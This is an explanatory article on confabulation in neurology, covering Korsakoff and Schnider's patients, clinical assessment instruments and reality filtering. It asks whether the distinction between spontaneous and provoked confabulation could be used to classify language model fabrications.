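# Spontaneous and provoked confabulation as a way to classify language model fabrications

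## Confabulation, anosognosia and language model fabrication

Confabulation is a false memory or account that a patient gives without intending to deceive. It follows several kinds of brain damage, most famously in Korsakoff syndrome, a lasting memory disorder that heavy drinking and vitamin B1 deficiency can cause. Neurologists have long distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which patients volunteer, from provoked confabulation, which they produce only under questioning. They also distinguish confabulation from anosognosia, the unawareness or denial of one's own neurological deficit. In recent years researchers have applied the term "confabulation" to the false statements that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, present as fact, and a few have applied its subdivisions too.

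### Three patients

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes Patient 1, a 58-year-old woman with severe amnesia after bleeding from a burst artery at the front of the brain. One morning on the ward, she got up, packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse. She explained that she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet. Her children were all adults by then, and Schnider (2003) adds that the "baby" was over 30. She did not think she was in a hospital, mistook another patient's room for her living room, and regularly got upset when people told her that her children had grown up.

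Spontaneous confabulation is confabulation that no question elicits. Researchers differ over the exact definition, and Schnider and colleagues used a strict one. They counted someone as a spontaneous confabulator only if that person had at some point acted on a false memory, because an examiner can never be sure that a story was unprompted (merely supervising a patient might prompt one). For example, a patient who talked of giving a speech to parliament would qualify only if he also acted on the false memory, such as by packing a suitcase to go and give the speech.

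Patient 16 in the same study was a 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car. She knew where she was and what day it was, and she soon managed her daily life alone, though she was very forgetful. In one test, she had to learn a list of words and recall it several times. Over the whole test she produced 37 words that were not on the list, while healthy people average about one. Most of these words came from other tests, some taken days before. But she never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief. Confabulation that occurs only in response to a question or a memory test, as hers did, is called provoked confabulation, and each wrong word is called an intrusion.

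A third woman, aged 83, had suffered strokes on both sides of the visual area at the back of the brain. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, report that she walked into objects and was clearly blind, but maintained that she could see. When someone asked her about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly and got it wrong. Her denial of blindness is anosognosia. (Gabriel Anton described such patients in 1899, which is why this form is Anton syndrome; Joseph Babinski introduced the word "anosognosia" in 1914.)

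Her answer about the tie and her denial of blindness were different kinds of error, although both occurred in the same illness. The answer was a false report about the world, prompted by a question, and the denial was a false estimate of her own abilities. The suitcase patient also had both problems, since she had no insight into her memory failure. Clinicians test for the two separately partly because they occur together so often.

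### From Korsakoff to Kopelman

In the late nineteenth century, Sergei Korsakoff noticed that many alcoholic patients with amnesia gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened. He called these accounts pseudo-reminiscences. Carl Wernicke and others soon preferred the term "confabulation", and in 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished two kinds. Momentary confabulations were false recollections that a patient voiced in conversation, usually in reply to a question. Bonhoeffer later described them as arising "out of embarrassment", on the theory that the patient was covering a gap in memory. Fantastic confabulations were elaborate stories that went well beyond what was needed to fill such a gap. Emil Kraepelin similarly distinguished "simple" confabulations, which distort a fact, a date or a detail, from "fantastic" ones, which are florid and implausible.

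Seventy years later, Berlyne (1972) opened *Confabulation* by complaining that psychiatry suffers from words "widely employed, poorly defined and variously interpreted", and held that "confabulation" had not received the scrutiny that "delusion" had. Berlyne kept Bonhoeffer's two types, momentary and fantastic, but defined them more precisely. According to the review by Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011), in *Confabulations (I)*, Berlyne's momentary confabulations were brief, always followed a question about the past, and consisted of real memories moved to the wrong time. Fantastic confabulations were spontaneous, sustained, wide-ranging, usually grandiose, and obvious in everyday conversation.

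This scheme groups together properties that don't always occur together. Another of Schnider and colleagues' patients, a 45-year-old man with a head injury, walked into a physician's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt. No question prompted him, which fits one of Berlyne's descriptions, but a deer hunt with friends is hardly grandiose and hunting may well have been one of his normal pastimes, which fits the other.

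Michael Kopelman's 1987 paper, "Two types of confabulation", made what triggers a confabulation the main criterion for classifying it. Kopelman replaced the terms "momentary" and "fantastic" with "provoked" and "spontaneous", which most clinicians now use. Provoked confabulation is common when amnesic patients take memory tests, and it resembles the mistakes healthy people make when they try to recall something after a long delay. Kopelman therefore suggested that it may be a normal response to a faulty memory. He suggested that spontaneous confabulation, which is rarer, may require frontal lobe dysfunction as well as amnesia.

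If that is right, a patient who gives only provoked confabulations has a damaged memory but otherwise responds as anyone with that memory would, while something else has gone wrong in the patient who packs a suitcase.

A case in Kopelman's (2023) *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* fits the proposal, but also shows that the labels are still hard to apply. The patient, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day, told staff that he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster. He had in fact married long ago, and the couple had since separated. His brain scan showed marked shrinkage of the frontal lobes, to which Kopelman attributed his "florid, spontaneous confabulation". But the main measure of this confabulation was a battery of questions, and several of the examples are answers he gave at interview. If "spontaneous" means "without being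 asked", it is hard to tell which of his statements qualify.

Others have raised the same worry about the whole scheme. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, credit Kopelman with separating phenomena that may have different causes, but object that some confabulations fit neither term. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues call the distinction's validity questionable and add that studies have not settled whether the two types are separate disorders or the mild and severe ends of a single disorder.

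### Double dissociation

Researchers usually approach that last question by looking for a double dissociation between two symptoms, in which some cases have only the first and others have only the second. This pattern is evidence that the symptoms are separate.

Showing that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders requires patients who have each one without the other. If some patients only produced intrusions on word lists, but every patient who acted on false memories also produced many intrusions, the two symptoms could be mild and severe grades of a single disorder. Only a patient who acts on false memories without producing many intrusions would be evidence against this. Four of the sixteen patients whom Schnider and colleagues tested, all of them severely amnesic, cover the possible combinations of the two symptoms.

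| Patient | Acted on false memories | Intrusions in the word-list test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (woman, 58, burst aneurysm) | Yes | 0 |
| 16 (woman, 42, road accident) | No | 37 |
| 2 (man, 45, motorcycle accident) | Yes | 26 |
| 14 (man, 48, cardiac arrest) | No | 1 |

The argument depends on Patients 1 and 16. Patient 2, the deer hunter, had both symptoms, which is consistent with either account. Patient 14 could recall none of the words after a delay but showed neither symptom, so severe amnesia does not by itself produce confabulation.

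We think it is fair to call this a double dissociation, though a narrower one than the names suggest. Patient 1 scored zero for provoked confabulation because Schnider and colleagues measured it only by intrusions on a word list. In conversation she confabulated floridly about her plans for the day and her stay in the "house". If false answers in conversation count as provoked, as they do for many authors, she had both symptoms. She was also usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list, and a person who offers few words has few chances to offer wrong ones. The study separates acting on false memories from making errors on a word list. Schnider later split the old categories into four forms, partly to keep such cases apart.

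A dissociation between the results of two tests is evidence of a dissociation between two disorders only to the extent that the tests measure those disorders well. The same will be true of any test on a language model.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard design, the transformer, each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and self-attention adjusts that vector based on the surrounding tokens, as Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*. The vectors pass through many layers of these adjustments. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at a given layer.

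From the final hidden state, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might assign 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.08 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.02 to all other tokens. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next.

Sampling means picking a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. With the numbers above, about one answer in twelve would name Sydney. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would name Canberra every time. A setting called the temperature, *T*, allows choices between these two. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Low temperatures favour the most probable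 token, and high ones give less probable tokens a greater chance.

How spread out the probabilities are is their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th token. If four tokens have 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 0.97 and three have 0.01 each, it is about 0.24 bits. As a measure of doubt, entropy takes no account of which token is right, so a model that puts 0.97 on "Sydney" has the same low entropy as one that puts 0.97 on "Canberra". Entropy can also be high for the harmless reason that the probability is split among several wordings of the same answer.

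Researchers often examine a model's internal states with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a hidden state. They collect hidden states from many examples with known labels, such as questions that the model answered correctly and questions that it got wrong, and fit one weight for each number in the state. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. If it does well on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the property. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information when it writes its answer.

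This procedure does not mark sentences as true or false. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, point out that a language model has no built-in fact-checking, although developers can add it from outside, for instance by having the system retrieve and cite documents. The model produces correct and incorrect dates by the same process and in the same tone.

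A model can also abstain, meaning it replies that it does not know or cannot answer. An abstention is a string of tokens like any other reply, so a model produces one only when training has made those tokens likely enough. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a common explanation for wrong answers, which is that training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged abstention. A hedged reply falls between an answer and an abstention. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, group "I am not sure but maybe ..." with abstention because both warn the reader.

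### Borrowing the clinical words

People commonly call a language model's false statements "hallucinations". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. A language model has no sensory experiences, so it cannot mistake one for reality. They propose "confabulation" instead, which they describe as producing narrative details that are wrong but "not recognized as such", shaped by existing knowledge, expectations and context. They argue that this matches how a model builds an answer from learned patterns and does not suggest that the model is conscious. They concede that the word is less familiar and less vivid.

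The case against "hallucination" is strong, and others agree with it. De Boer and colleagues also hold that model errors involve no perception and that "confabulation" describes them better, and Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, calls it the better-calibrated borrowing. The case for "confabulation" is weaker, because describing a detail as unrecognised as false implies somebody who might have recognised it, so this term also makes a psychological assumption. Sui and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Confabulation*, class both terms as anthropomorphizing analogies.

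Smith and colleagues also draw an anatomical analogy, likening a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right, and human oversight to the missing hemisphere. The clinical evidence supports this analogy less than they suppose, since the lesion studies that Lorente-Rovira and colleagues review link confabulation mainly to damage in the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes. De Boer and colleagues more carefully limit the comparison to observable behaviour, such as filling gaps with something coherent, and say that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

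There is a plainer option. Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' preferences in which about 40% favoured "fabrication". As a name for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact without marking doubt, it has the advantage of leaving the clinical comparison open. ("Confabulation", meanwhile, has acquired conflicting definitions within machine learning itself.)

Some papers go further and borrow the subdivisions of confabulation. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) studies prompts that refer the model to a section that does not exist, and likens the effect to provoked confabulation, in which a question about a false memory draws out more of it. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applies the term to healthy people who invent answers to questions they can't answer, and collects the inventions in a dataset for studying model errors.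 One such answer, about an American retirement account, included an invented flat 15% tax on withdrawals. This use of the term keeps the provoking question, but a volunteer who knows that the answer is a guess lacks the sincerity that distinguishes confabulation from ordinary invention.

These analogies can be apt without helping to classify fabrications. It is harder to show that the clinical distinctions correspond to kinds of fabrication that can be measured. For the spontaneous and provoked forms, this would require a rule for telling them apart in a model's output. It would also require a contrast like the one between Patients 1 and 16, in which one model or setting produced many spontaneous fabrications and few provoked ones, and another did the reverse. For anosognosia, it would require a measure of whether a model registers what it lacks, separate from any count of its false statements.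 The blind woman's doctors likewise had her denial as evidence, in addition to her answer about the tie.

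## How clinicians assess confabulation

Clinicians look for confabulation by testing patients with word lists, interviewing them and watching how they behave on the ward. These methods often give different results for the same patient. Much of the dispute over whether confabulation is one disorder or several arises because researchers chose different methods.

### Word lists

Most amnesic patients take a word-list test anyway, so counting their intrusions adds little work. The usual choice is the California Verbal Learning Test. In *Intrusions and provoked and spontaneous confabulations on memory tests in Korsakoff's syndrome*, Rensen, Oosterman and colleagues (2017) gave the Dutch version to 51 patients. The examiner presents a shopping list of 16 words (herbs and spices, fruits, clothing and tools) five times, and the patient recalls as many as possible each time. The examiner then presents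 a second list as a distraction and asks the patient to recall it. Finally, the patient recalls the first list again, once immediately and once after 20 minutes.

Intrusions can be related or unrelated to the words on the list. If the list contained several fruits but no pear, "pear" would be a related intrusion and "elephant" an unrelated one. Patients can also mistakenly recall a word from the other list. Earlier studies had found that unrelated intrusions best distinguish patients who confabulate, perhaps because even patients who don't confabulate find it hard to reject a closely associated word.

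All 51 patients confabulated in daily life, according to their caregivers, and they averaged 18 intrusions each. But the number of intrusions correlated only weakly with the caregivers' ratings of confabulation on the ward, at 0.15 for spontaneous confabulation and 0.17 for provoked (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was slightly higher for unrelated intrusions, at 0.20 for both types of confabulation, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Rensen and colleagues conclude that intrusions and clinical confabulation are probably different phenomena, and they advise clinicians to measure confabulation with an instrument designed for it.

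### Interviews

The best-known test for confabulation is the Confabulation Battery, which Gianfranco Dalla Barba published in 1993. The examiner asks about the patient's own past, general knowledge, the current time and place, and plans for the future. *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools...* (Heirene, John and Roderique-Davies, 2018) reports that one version has 64 questions and takes about half an hour. A longer version has 15 questions in each of 11 categories. The examiner marks every answer as correct, wrong, confabulated or "I don't know".

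Clinicians ask some questions to which the correct answer is "I don't know," such as "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?" Almost nobody could remember, so the examiner counts any other reply as a confabulation. The examiner can score the reply without checking the patient's history with relatives.

The "I don't know" questions detect fewer confabulating patients than one might expect. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) gave the battery to 19 amnesic patients. All of them confabulated on at least one question, but they did so too rarely on the "I don't know" questions for the researchers to analyse those separately. Eighteen patients confabulated on questions about personal events, compared with five on questions about facts. Patients with a severe memory disorder can evidently admit that they don't know about a date in 1985 and still give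 a false account of yesterday.

In the Provoked Confabulation Test, which Cooper, Shanks and Venneri introduced in 2006, the examiner shows the patient five picture cards. The patient names the pictures and makes up a short story about them. After a short delay, the patient retells the story and answers questions about the pictures. Some of these questions have no answer. If a card showed only a doctor, for instance, the examiner might ask which ward the doctor works on. Any reply other than "I don't know" counts as a provoked confabulation.

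Both instruments consist of questions, so neither can detect a confabulation that the patient volunteers. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a man with Alzheimer's disease who told his doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could spend time with a lover. He was also certain that his sister was stealing from his house. When he took the Confabulation Battery, his family and friends were still describing florid confabulation, but he answered all 165 questions correctly.

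This looks like spontaneous confabulation without the provoked kind, but the man took the battery only once, almost three years after his first visit, and Belli and colleagues accept that earlier testing might have found provoked confabulations. His beliefs could also have been delusions. Belli and colleagues preferred "confabulation" because he seemed worried rather than jealous or enraged, and because the stories had some basis in fact (his wife had filed for divorce, and his sister regularly looked after the house).

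### Ratings by caregivers

A Dutch group developed the Nijmegen–Venray Confabulation List (NVCL-20) to cover both spontaneous and provoked confabulation. A nurse or other caregiver who knows the patient well rates 20 items on a five-point scale, which takes five to ten minutes. In the original scoring, nine items make up the spontaneous score, including whether the patient tells false stories unprompted, speaks of visitors who never came, or gets up mid-conversation to take care of a dog. Three items make up the provoked score. They rate whether the patient answers correctly about yesterday, answers correctly about plans for the day or weekend, and admits to not remembering something.

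A high provoked score may partly reflect poor memory. When a nurse asks about yesterday, one patient may have forgotten and reply "I don't know", while another describes an imaginary trip to the seaside. Only the second has confabulated, but neither has answered correctly, so a caregiver who follows the wording could give both a high score on that item.

Rensen (2021), in *Confabulations in Alcoholic Korsakoff's Syndrome*, tested the list on 252 patients using factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. Rensen named the four resulting groups provoked confabulations, spontaneous confabulations, severity of spontaneous confabulations, and distorted sense of reality. Rensen dropped the total score from the revised version because no single factor underlay all the items. This seems to support the view that provoked and spontaneous confabulation are separate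 disorders, but Rensen concedes that the result may be unsurprising, because the list's designers chose the items to capture that distinction.

The "provoked" group now included items on whether the patient knew the date, knew the place and could remember people's names, all of which test memory and orientation. The item on admitting to not remembering did not fit in this group. It was the only item about whether a patient says "I don't know" when that is the right answer. Patients with a more distorted sense of reality tended to admit their forgetting *more* often. Rensen considered this implausible and deleted the item.

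The items on acting on a confabulation also fell into a different group from the items on whether, and how often, the patient confabulates spontaneously. Volunteering a false story and acting on one therefore appear to be slightly different symptoms, even when the same nurse rates both.

### Whether the patient acts

The last method is to watch whether the patient acts on a false memory. Schnider and colleagues made this their criterion in 1996 because an examiner can never rule out having prompted a remark, whereas packing a suitcase is a sign of a false belief whatever prompted it. Berlyne had proposed the same criterion in 1972. (It might also suit AI agents, language models that can take actions as well as write.)

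The criterion was also meant to keep severity out of the definition. Earlier researchers had required spontaneous confabulations to be "grandiose" or "elaborate", or had called severe confabulations spontaneous and moderate ones provoked. Schnider and colleagues objected that these descriptions are arbitrary and need not go together with a lack of prompting.

They applied the rule to their 16 patients in Bern. All of them could recall at most four words from the list after a delay, so that differences in confabulation would not simply reflect differences in amnesia. Examiners, doctors and nurses reported whether each patient had ever acted on a confabulation, and six had. One of the six had done so only very occasionally, but still met the yes-or-no criterion.

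A 53-year-old woman with a burst aneurysm invented a story to explain why the hospital had to be in another city, and she described unrealistic activities when someone asked about her plans for the day. Some of what she said was bizarre, but the researchers did not count her as a spontaneous confabulator because she told these stories only in reply to questions and never tried to carry out the plans.

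The six patients who confabulated spontaneously did not produce more intrusions than the other ten (*U* = 29, *p* = 0.9), as they should have if spontaneous confabulation were the severe form of provoked confabulation. There are 60 ways to pair one of the six with one of the ten, and *U* is the number of pairs in which the patient from one particular group had more intrusions. If the groups did not differ, the expected number would be 30.

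A moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small, so the individual patients matter more. Besides patients 1 and 16, another spontaneous confabulator had an intrusion count in the healthy range, at 3, and two more patients who never acted on a false memory produced 19 and 20 intrusions. One woman had both symptoms and produced the most intrusions, 65. Schnider and colleagues concluded that the two forms are separate disorders. Their conclusion depends on intrusions being a fair measure of provoked confabulation, which the later Korsakoff study gives reason to doubt.

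Action is also an imperfect sign. A patient who is paralysed, apathetic or closely supervised may believe a false story without acting on it. Nahum and colleagues also mention the opposite case, in which rare patients are disoriented and behave in ways that make no sense in a hospital, but hardly speak and so never confabulate.

### Schnider's four forms

In 2008 Schnider replaced the two categories, spontaneous and provoked, with four, and a 2012 study by Nahum and colleagues tested them on 29 amnesic patients in Geneva. Intrusions became a separate category, and momentary confabulation kept roughly the meaning Bonhoeffer had given it. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients were disoriented and acted on their confabulated memories. Fantastic confabulations were stories that made no sense or conflicted with common notions of reality.

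| Form | Measure in the 2012 study | Patients who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | More than 4 wrong words in the word-list test | 9 of 27 |
| Momentary confabulation | Any confabulated answer in the Confabulation Battery | 19 of 19 |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acting on a false memory, with disorientation | 10 of 29 |
| Fantastic confabulation | Nonsensical or implausible stories | 1 of 29 |

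The behaviourally spontaneous group included five patients who repeatedly tried to leave for work and one who tried to leave for the airport. A woman prepared for dinner guests who were not coming. One man believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly.

Intrusions did not correlate significantly with confabulated answers in the battery (correlation 0.22), and they did not distinguish the patients who acted on false memories from those who did not. The patient with fantastic confabulations gave 21 confabulated answers in the battery, more than anyone else, but produced only one intrusion. Nahum and colleagues cite three patients with the reverse pattern, many intrusions and few or no momentary confabulations. Only one of the three had taken the Confabulation Battery, and that patient had seven intrusions and one confabulated answer. For the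 other two, the evidence is a short questionnaire that included questions about invented people, places and words.

Momentary and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation overlapped. Patients who acted on their false memories gave an average of 10 confabulated answers in the battery, compared with 5 for the others (*p* = 0.04). But some of the battery's questions are about time and place, and disorientation is part of the definition of behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Without those questions, the averages fell to 4.3 and 1.7, and the difference was no longer significant.

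The same circularity weakens the study's most striking result. A 20-item orientation questionnaire alone correctly sorted 93% of patients by whether they belonged to the behaviourally spontaneous confabulation group, but the researchers had already required disorientation for membership of that group.

Nahum and colleagues also report a double dissociation between these two forms. One patient confabulated seven times in the battery but did not act on the confabulations, and another acted on false memories but confabulated only once in the battery. The second patient is weak evidence, since the researchers describe behaviourally spontaneous confabulation as a special case of the momentary form and do not claim that the two are fully separate.

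The fantastic confabulator was a 34-year-old man whose brain had lacked oxygen during a cardiac arrest. He said he was a spy and that a helicopter full of armed soldiers had landed in his garden the day before to kill him. He spent most of his time in bed but occasionally tried to leave the unit, without explaining why. He met the action criterion only if the spy story was his reason for trying to leave. Nahum and colleagues left him out of the behaviourally spontaneous group.

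### One disorder or several

Several researchers, including Dalla Barba in the 1990s, have held that spontaneous confabulation is just a more severe form of the same disorder as provoked confabulation. Schnider and colleagues replied that some of these studies had built severity into their definitions. A researcher who counts only "spectacular" false memories as spontaneous will find that spontaneous confabulation is more severe.

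Still, if spontaneous and provoked confabulation were the severe and mild symptoms of a single disorder, everyone with the spontaneous kind would also have the provoked kind. Rensen and colleagues found this pattern in their 51 Korsakoff patients. Everyone who confabulated spontaneously also had provoked confabulations, and seven patients had only the provoked kind.

However, the NVCL-20 almost guarantees this result. Almost no one with Korsakoff syndrome can correctly say what happened yesterday, and that failure alone raises the provoked score above its minimum. To show only spontaneous confabulation, a patient with amnesia would have to remember yesterday and know the plans for the weekend.

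Other results from the same patients support the view that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders. Patients with worse memory tended to show more provoked confabulation (a correlation of −0.37), but memory had almost no relation to spontaneous confabulation (−0.09). If spontaneous confabulation were a more severe form of the same disorder, its link to memory should have been at least as strong. The wording of the items may again explain part of the difference, since the provoked score partly measures memory. The researchers also ran many correlations, which makes chance findings more likely.

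Alzheimer's disease offers another comparison because it worsens gradually. El Haj and Larøi (2017), in *Provoked and spontaneous confabulations in Alzheimer's disease*, questioned patients in the mild to moderate stages about personal and general knowledge, and had nurses and medical staff rate their spontaneous confabulation. The patients gave more provoked confabulations than healthy controls, but the staff saw spontaneous ones only occasionally. Spontaneous confabulation was related to general cognitive functioning but not to executive functioning (skills such as planning and switching between tasks). El Haj, Colombel and colleagues (2020), in *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*, add that it was also associated with poor orientation in time. Belli and colleagues likewise describe provoked confabulations as more frequent early in the disease and spontaneous ones as typical of advanced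 stages.

A single worsening disorder would produce this order of appearance, but so would two disorders if the second required damage to a part of the brain that the disease usually reaches later. Following the same patients for years with the same instruments would help decide between these explanations, especially if some patients developed the spontaneous form without the provoked one.

Intrusions on word lists are probably separate from other forms of confabulation. Two studies by Schnider's group and one by independent researchers found no reliable relation between intrusions and either false stories or actions based on them. The evidence for separating false answers in conversation from actions based on false memories is much weaker. It comes from a few unusual patients and from tests of the underlying causes.

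### Problems with the measures

The samples of 16 and 29 patients are small but typical for this field, and some comparisons include even fewer patients because of missing tests. Heirene and colleagues found only two studies that evaluated instruments for confabulation in alcohol-related disorders. Of all 43 studies in their review, which also covered memory and other abilities, 72% had fewer than 25 patients with such a disorder.

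Raters often know the patient's diagnosis, which can bias their scores. To validate the NVCL-20, its developers compared 28 Korsakoff patients with 24 people who had milder alcohol-related impairment. The Korsakoff patients received clearly worse scores, but the caregivers knew who had which diagnosis. The current American psychiatric manual classifies Korsakoff syndrome under a disorder of the "amnestic confabulatory type", so a nurse who has read the patient's file already expects confabulation. Even so, two caregivers rating the same Korsakoff patient agreed only moderately on the provoked score (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they agreed better on the spontaneous score (0.79).

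Schnider and colleagues noticed that some amnesic patients produced intrusions only in their first memory tests, while others began producing them months later. A classification based on a single session may therefore not fit the same patient a few months earlier or later.

Tests meant to measure provoked confabulation do not necessarily measure the same thing. In the figures that Heirene and colleagues report, confabulation scores on two such tests, the Confabulation Battery and the Provoked Confabulation Test, correlated at just 0.11. The Provoked Confabulation Test agreed better with the NVCL-20, though its correlation was slightly higher with the *spontaneous* score (0.48) than with the provoked one (0.39). In *Interventions for confabulation*, Francis, MacCallum and Pierce (2022) reviewed 11 studies of treatments. Most of the treatments reduced or eliminated confabulation, but the reviewers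 could not adequately compare them without standardised measures.

"Spontaneous" is no better defined. Belli and colleagues also describe a 77-year-old woman who talked about journeys she had never made, especially when she saw pictures of cities around the world. They class her stories as spontaneous, meaning independent of any external stimulus, although the pictures were evidently a stimulus. Under Schnider's rule, the stories would count as spontaneous only if she had also acted on them, for instance by packing for a trip.

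## What causes spontaneous and provoked confabulation

If spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders, they probably have different causes, and a test for one cause should identify only the patients with the corresponding form. Most proposed causes are meant to explain why patients tell false stories. Armin Schnider instead began by asking why some patients act as though the stories were true.

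### Reality filtering

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after an aneurysm burst. She was convinced she worked at the clinic and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. Like the woman with the suitcase, she was acting on a real duty from her past.

Schnider proposes that before a person becomes aware of a memory, the brain normally marks whether it applies to the present. This process is called reality filtering. If it fails, an old duty feels current, and the patient acts as anyone with that duty would.

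On this account, spontaneous confabulators should store new information about as well as other amnesic patients but confuse what they have just seen with what they saw earlier. Schnider's group first noticed this pattern in a 62-year-old woman whose stroke had cut a connection to the underside of the frontal lobes. She could recognise words she had learned an hour or two before, but when she saw a word from each of two lists, she could not tell which she had learned first.

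Many amnesic patients would fail such a direct question about order, so Schnider and colleagues devised an indirect test. The patient sees a series of 120 line drawings, each for two seconds, and says whether each one has already appeared in the series. Eight of the drawings come back five times each, so the patient can correctly say "yes" (a hit) 40 times. A "yes" to any of the other 80 presentations, which are all first appearances, is a false positive. About an hour later, the patient does a second run with the drawings rearranged, and the examiner asks for repetitions within this run only.

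In the first run, the patient can simply say "yes" to whatever looks familiar. In the second run, drawings look familiar from the start, so a patient who still relies on familiarity will say "yes" to many that have not yet appeared in that run. The score, called temporal context confusion (TCC), is the increase in false positives (FP) relative to hits:

TCC = FP₂/Hits₂ − FP₁/Hits₁

For example, suppose a patient has 2 false positives and 38 hits in the first run, then 20 false positives and 34 hits in the second. The ratios are about 0.05 and 0.59, so the TCC is about 0.54. In Schnider's early studies, healthy people and amnesic patients who did not confabulate scored below 0.3, while patients who acted on false memories scored 0.3 or more. A habit of saying "yes" does not raise the score. Someone who said "yes" to every drawing in both runs would have a TCC of 80/40 − 80/40, or zero.

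Five of the six spontaneous confabulators in the 1996 study took this test, and each scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy control. The other amnesic patients did no worse than the controls. The first run alone did not distinguish the two groups of patients, so the spontaneous confabulators were not simply worse at storing pictures. The score did not correlate significantly with the number of intrusions (−0.20). These results are better evidence for two disorders than the intrusion counts alone, because they link acting on false memories to a specific failure that patients with many intrusions do not necessarily have.

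In the 2012 study by Nahum and colleagues, the patients who acted on false memories had an average TCC of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the others. The groups' scores overlapped this time. If each of the 10 confabulators is paired with each of the 18 other patients, the confabulator had the lower score in about 21 of the 180 pairs.

Nahum and colleagues gave a second test, which grew out of a comparison with animal learning. An animal that has learned to expect food after a signal normally stops responding to the signal once the food stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. The psychiatrist kept looking for patients even though she never found any waiting for her. Schnider suspected that she was failing at extinction, and that reality filtering uses the same brain signal as extinction.

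In this test, the patient repeatedly sees the same two faces and predicts which one will have a black disk on its nose. The disk stays with one face for several trials. Then the patient chooses that face and no disk appears, which means that it has moved to the other face, and the patient should switch. Patients who acted on false memories stuck with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients. This error rate and a score for delayed recall together sorted 93% of the patients correctly, and the TCC did not improve the sorting. The result does not depend on the orientation questionnaire, so it escapes most of the circularity that weakened the study's other classification. (In an earlier study, the two groups had been equally good at learning which face had the disk. In 2012 they differed significantly on this too, so a more general learning problem may explain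 part of the gap.)

The brain evidence fits reasonably well. The patients' injuries overlap most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, and healthy people activate the same region during repeated runs of the picture test. Monkeys with damage there have trouble specifically with extinction. In healthy people, electrical recordings from the scalp show a distinctive response 200 to 300 milliseconds after a drawing first appears in the second run, while responses that reflect recognition come at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider also reports that patients stopped confabulating and became oriented again as their performance on the picture test recovered. This may be the most persuasive finding because it compares patients with themselves rather than with people who have different injuries.

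Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that the brain could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in 200 to 300 milliseconds. This objection seems misplaced, because reality filtering is not supposed to check a memory's content. Their other objection is harder to answer. The two runs of the picture test take place within about an hour, while patients confabulate about periods of their lives that ended decades ago. Patients who make mistakes on the test also tend to confabulate in this way, but that does not show that both have the same cause.

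Schnider concedes several limits. Patients with very severe amnesia may remember nothing from the first run, and so have nothing to confuse with the second. One patient was so wary of the second run that he refused to call any drawing a repetition. His confusion became apparent only when the examiners repeated the test and told him that correct recognitions would also count. The score also seems to predict less well when researchers choose patients by the cause of their brain damage without matching them for the severity of their amnesia. Only a minority of people with the typical injury develop lasting confusion about reality, so the injury cannot be the whole explanation. Most of the supporting studies come from Schnider's own group.

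Schnider intends the theory to explain behaviourally spontaneous confabulation and disorientation. He says that it accounts for momentary confabulation in only a small proportion of patients and does not account for intrusions.

### Strategic retrieval

In a chapter also titled *Confabulation*, Morris Moscovitch (1995) attributes confabulation to a failure to search memory properly and check the result. He distinguishes two kinds of retrieval. In associative retrieval, a cue such as a friend's name automatically brings a memory to mind. Strategic retrieval takes effort. Someone trying to remember what they did two Saturdays ago might first work out the date, then recall who was visiting that weekend, and finally check that the memory they retrieve is from the right day.

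According to Moscovitch, patients confabulate when a faulty memory comes to mind and they state it without checking it properly. Moscovitch says the more common error is giving no answer, which happens when no memory comes to mind and the patient fails to search further.

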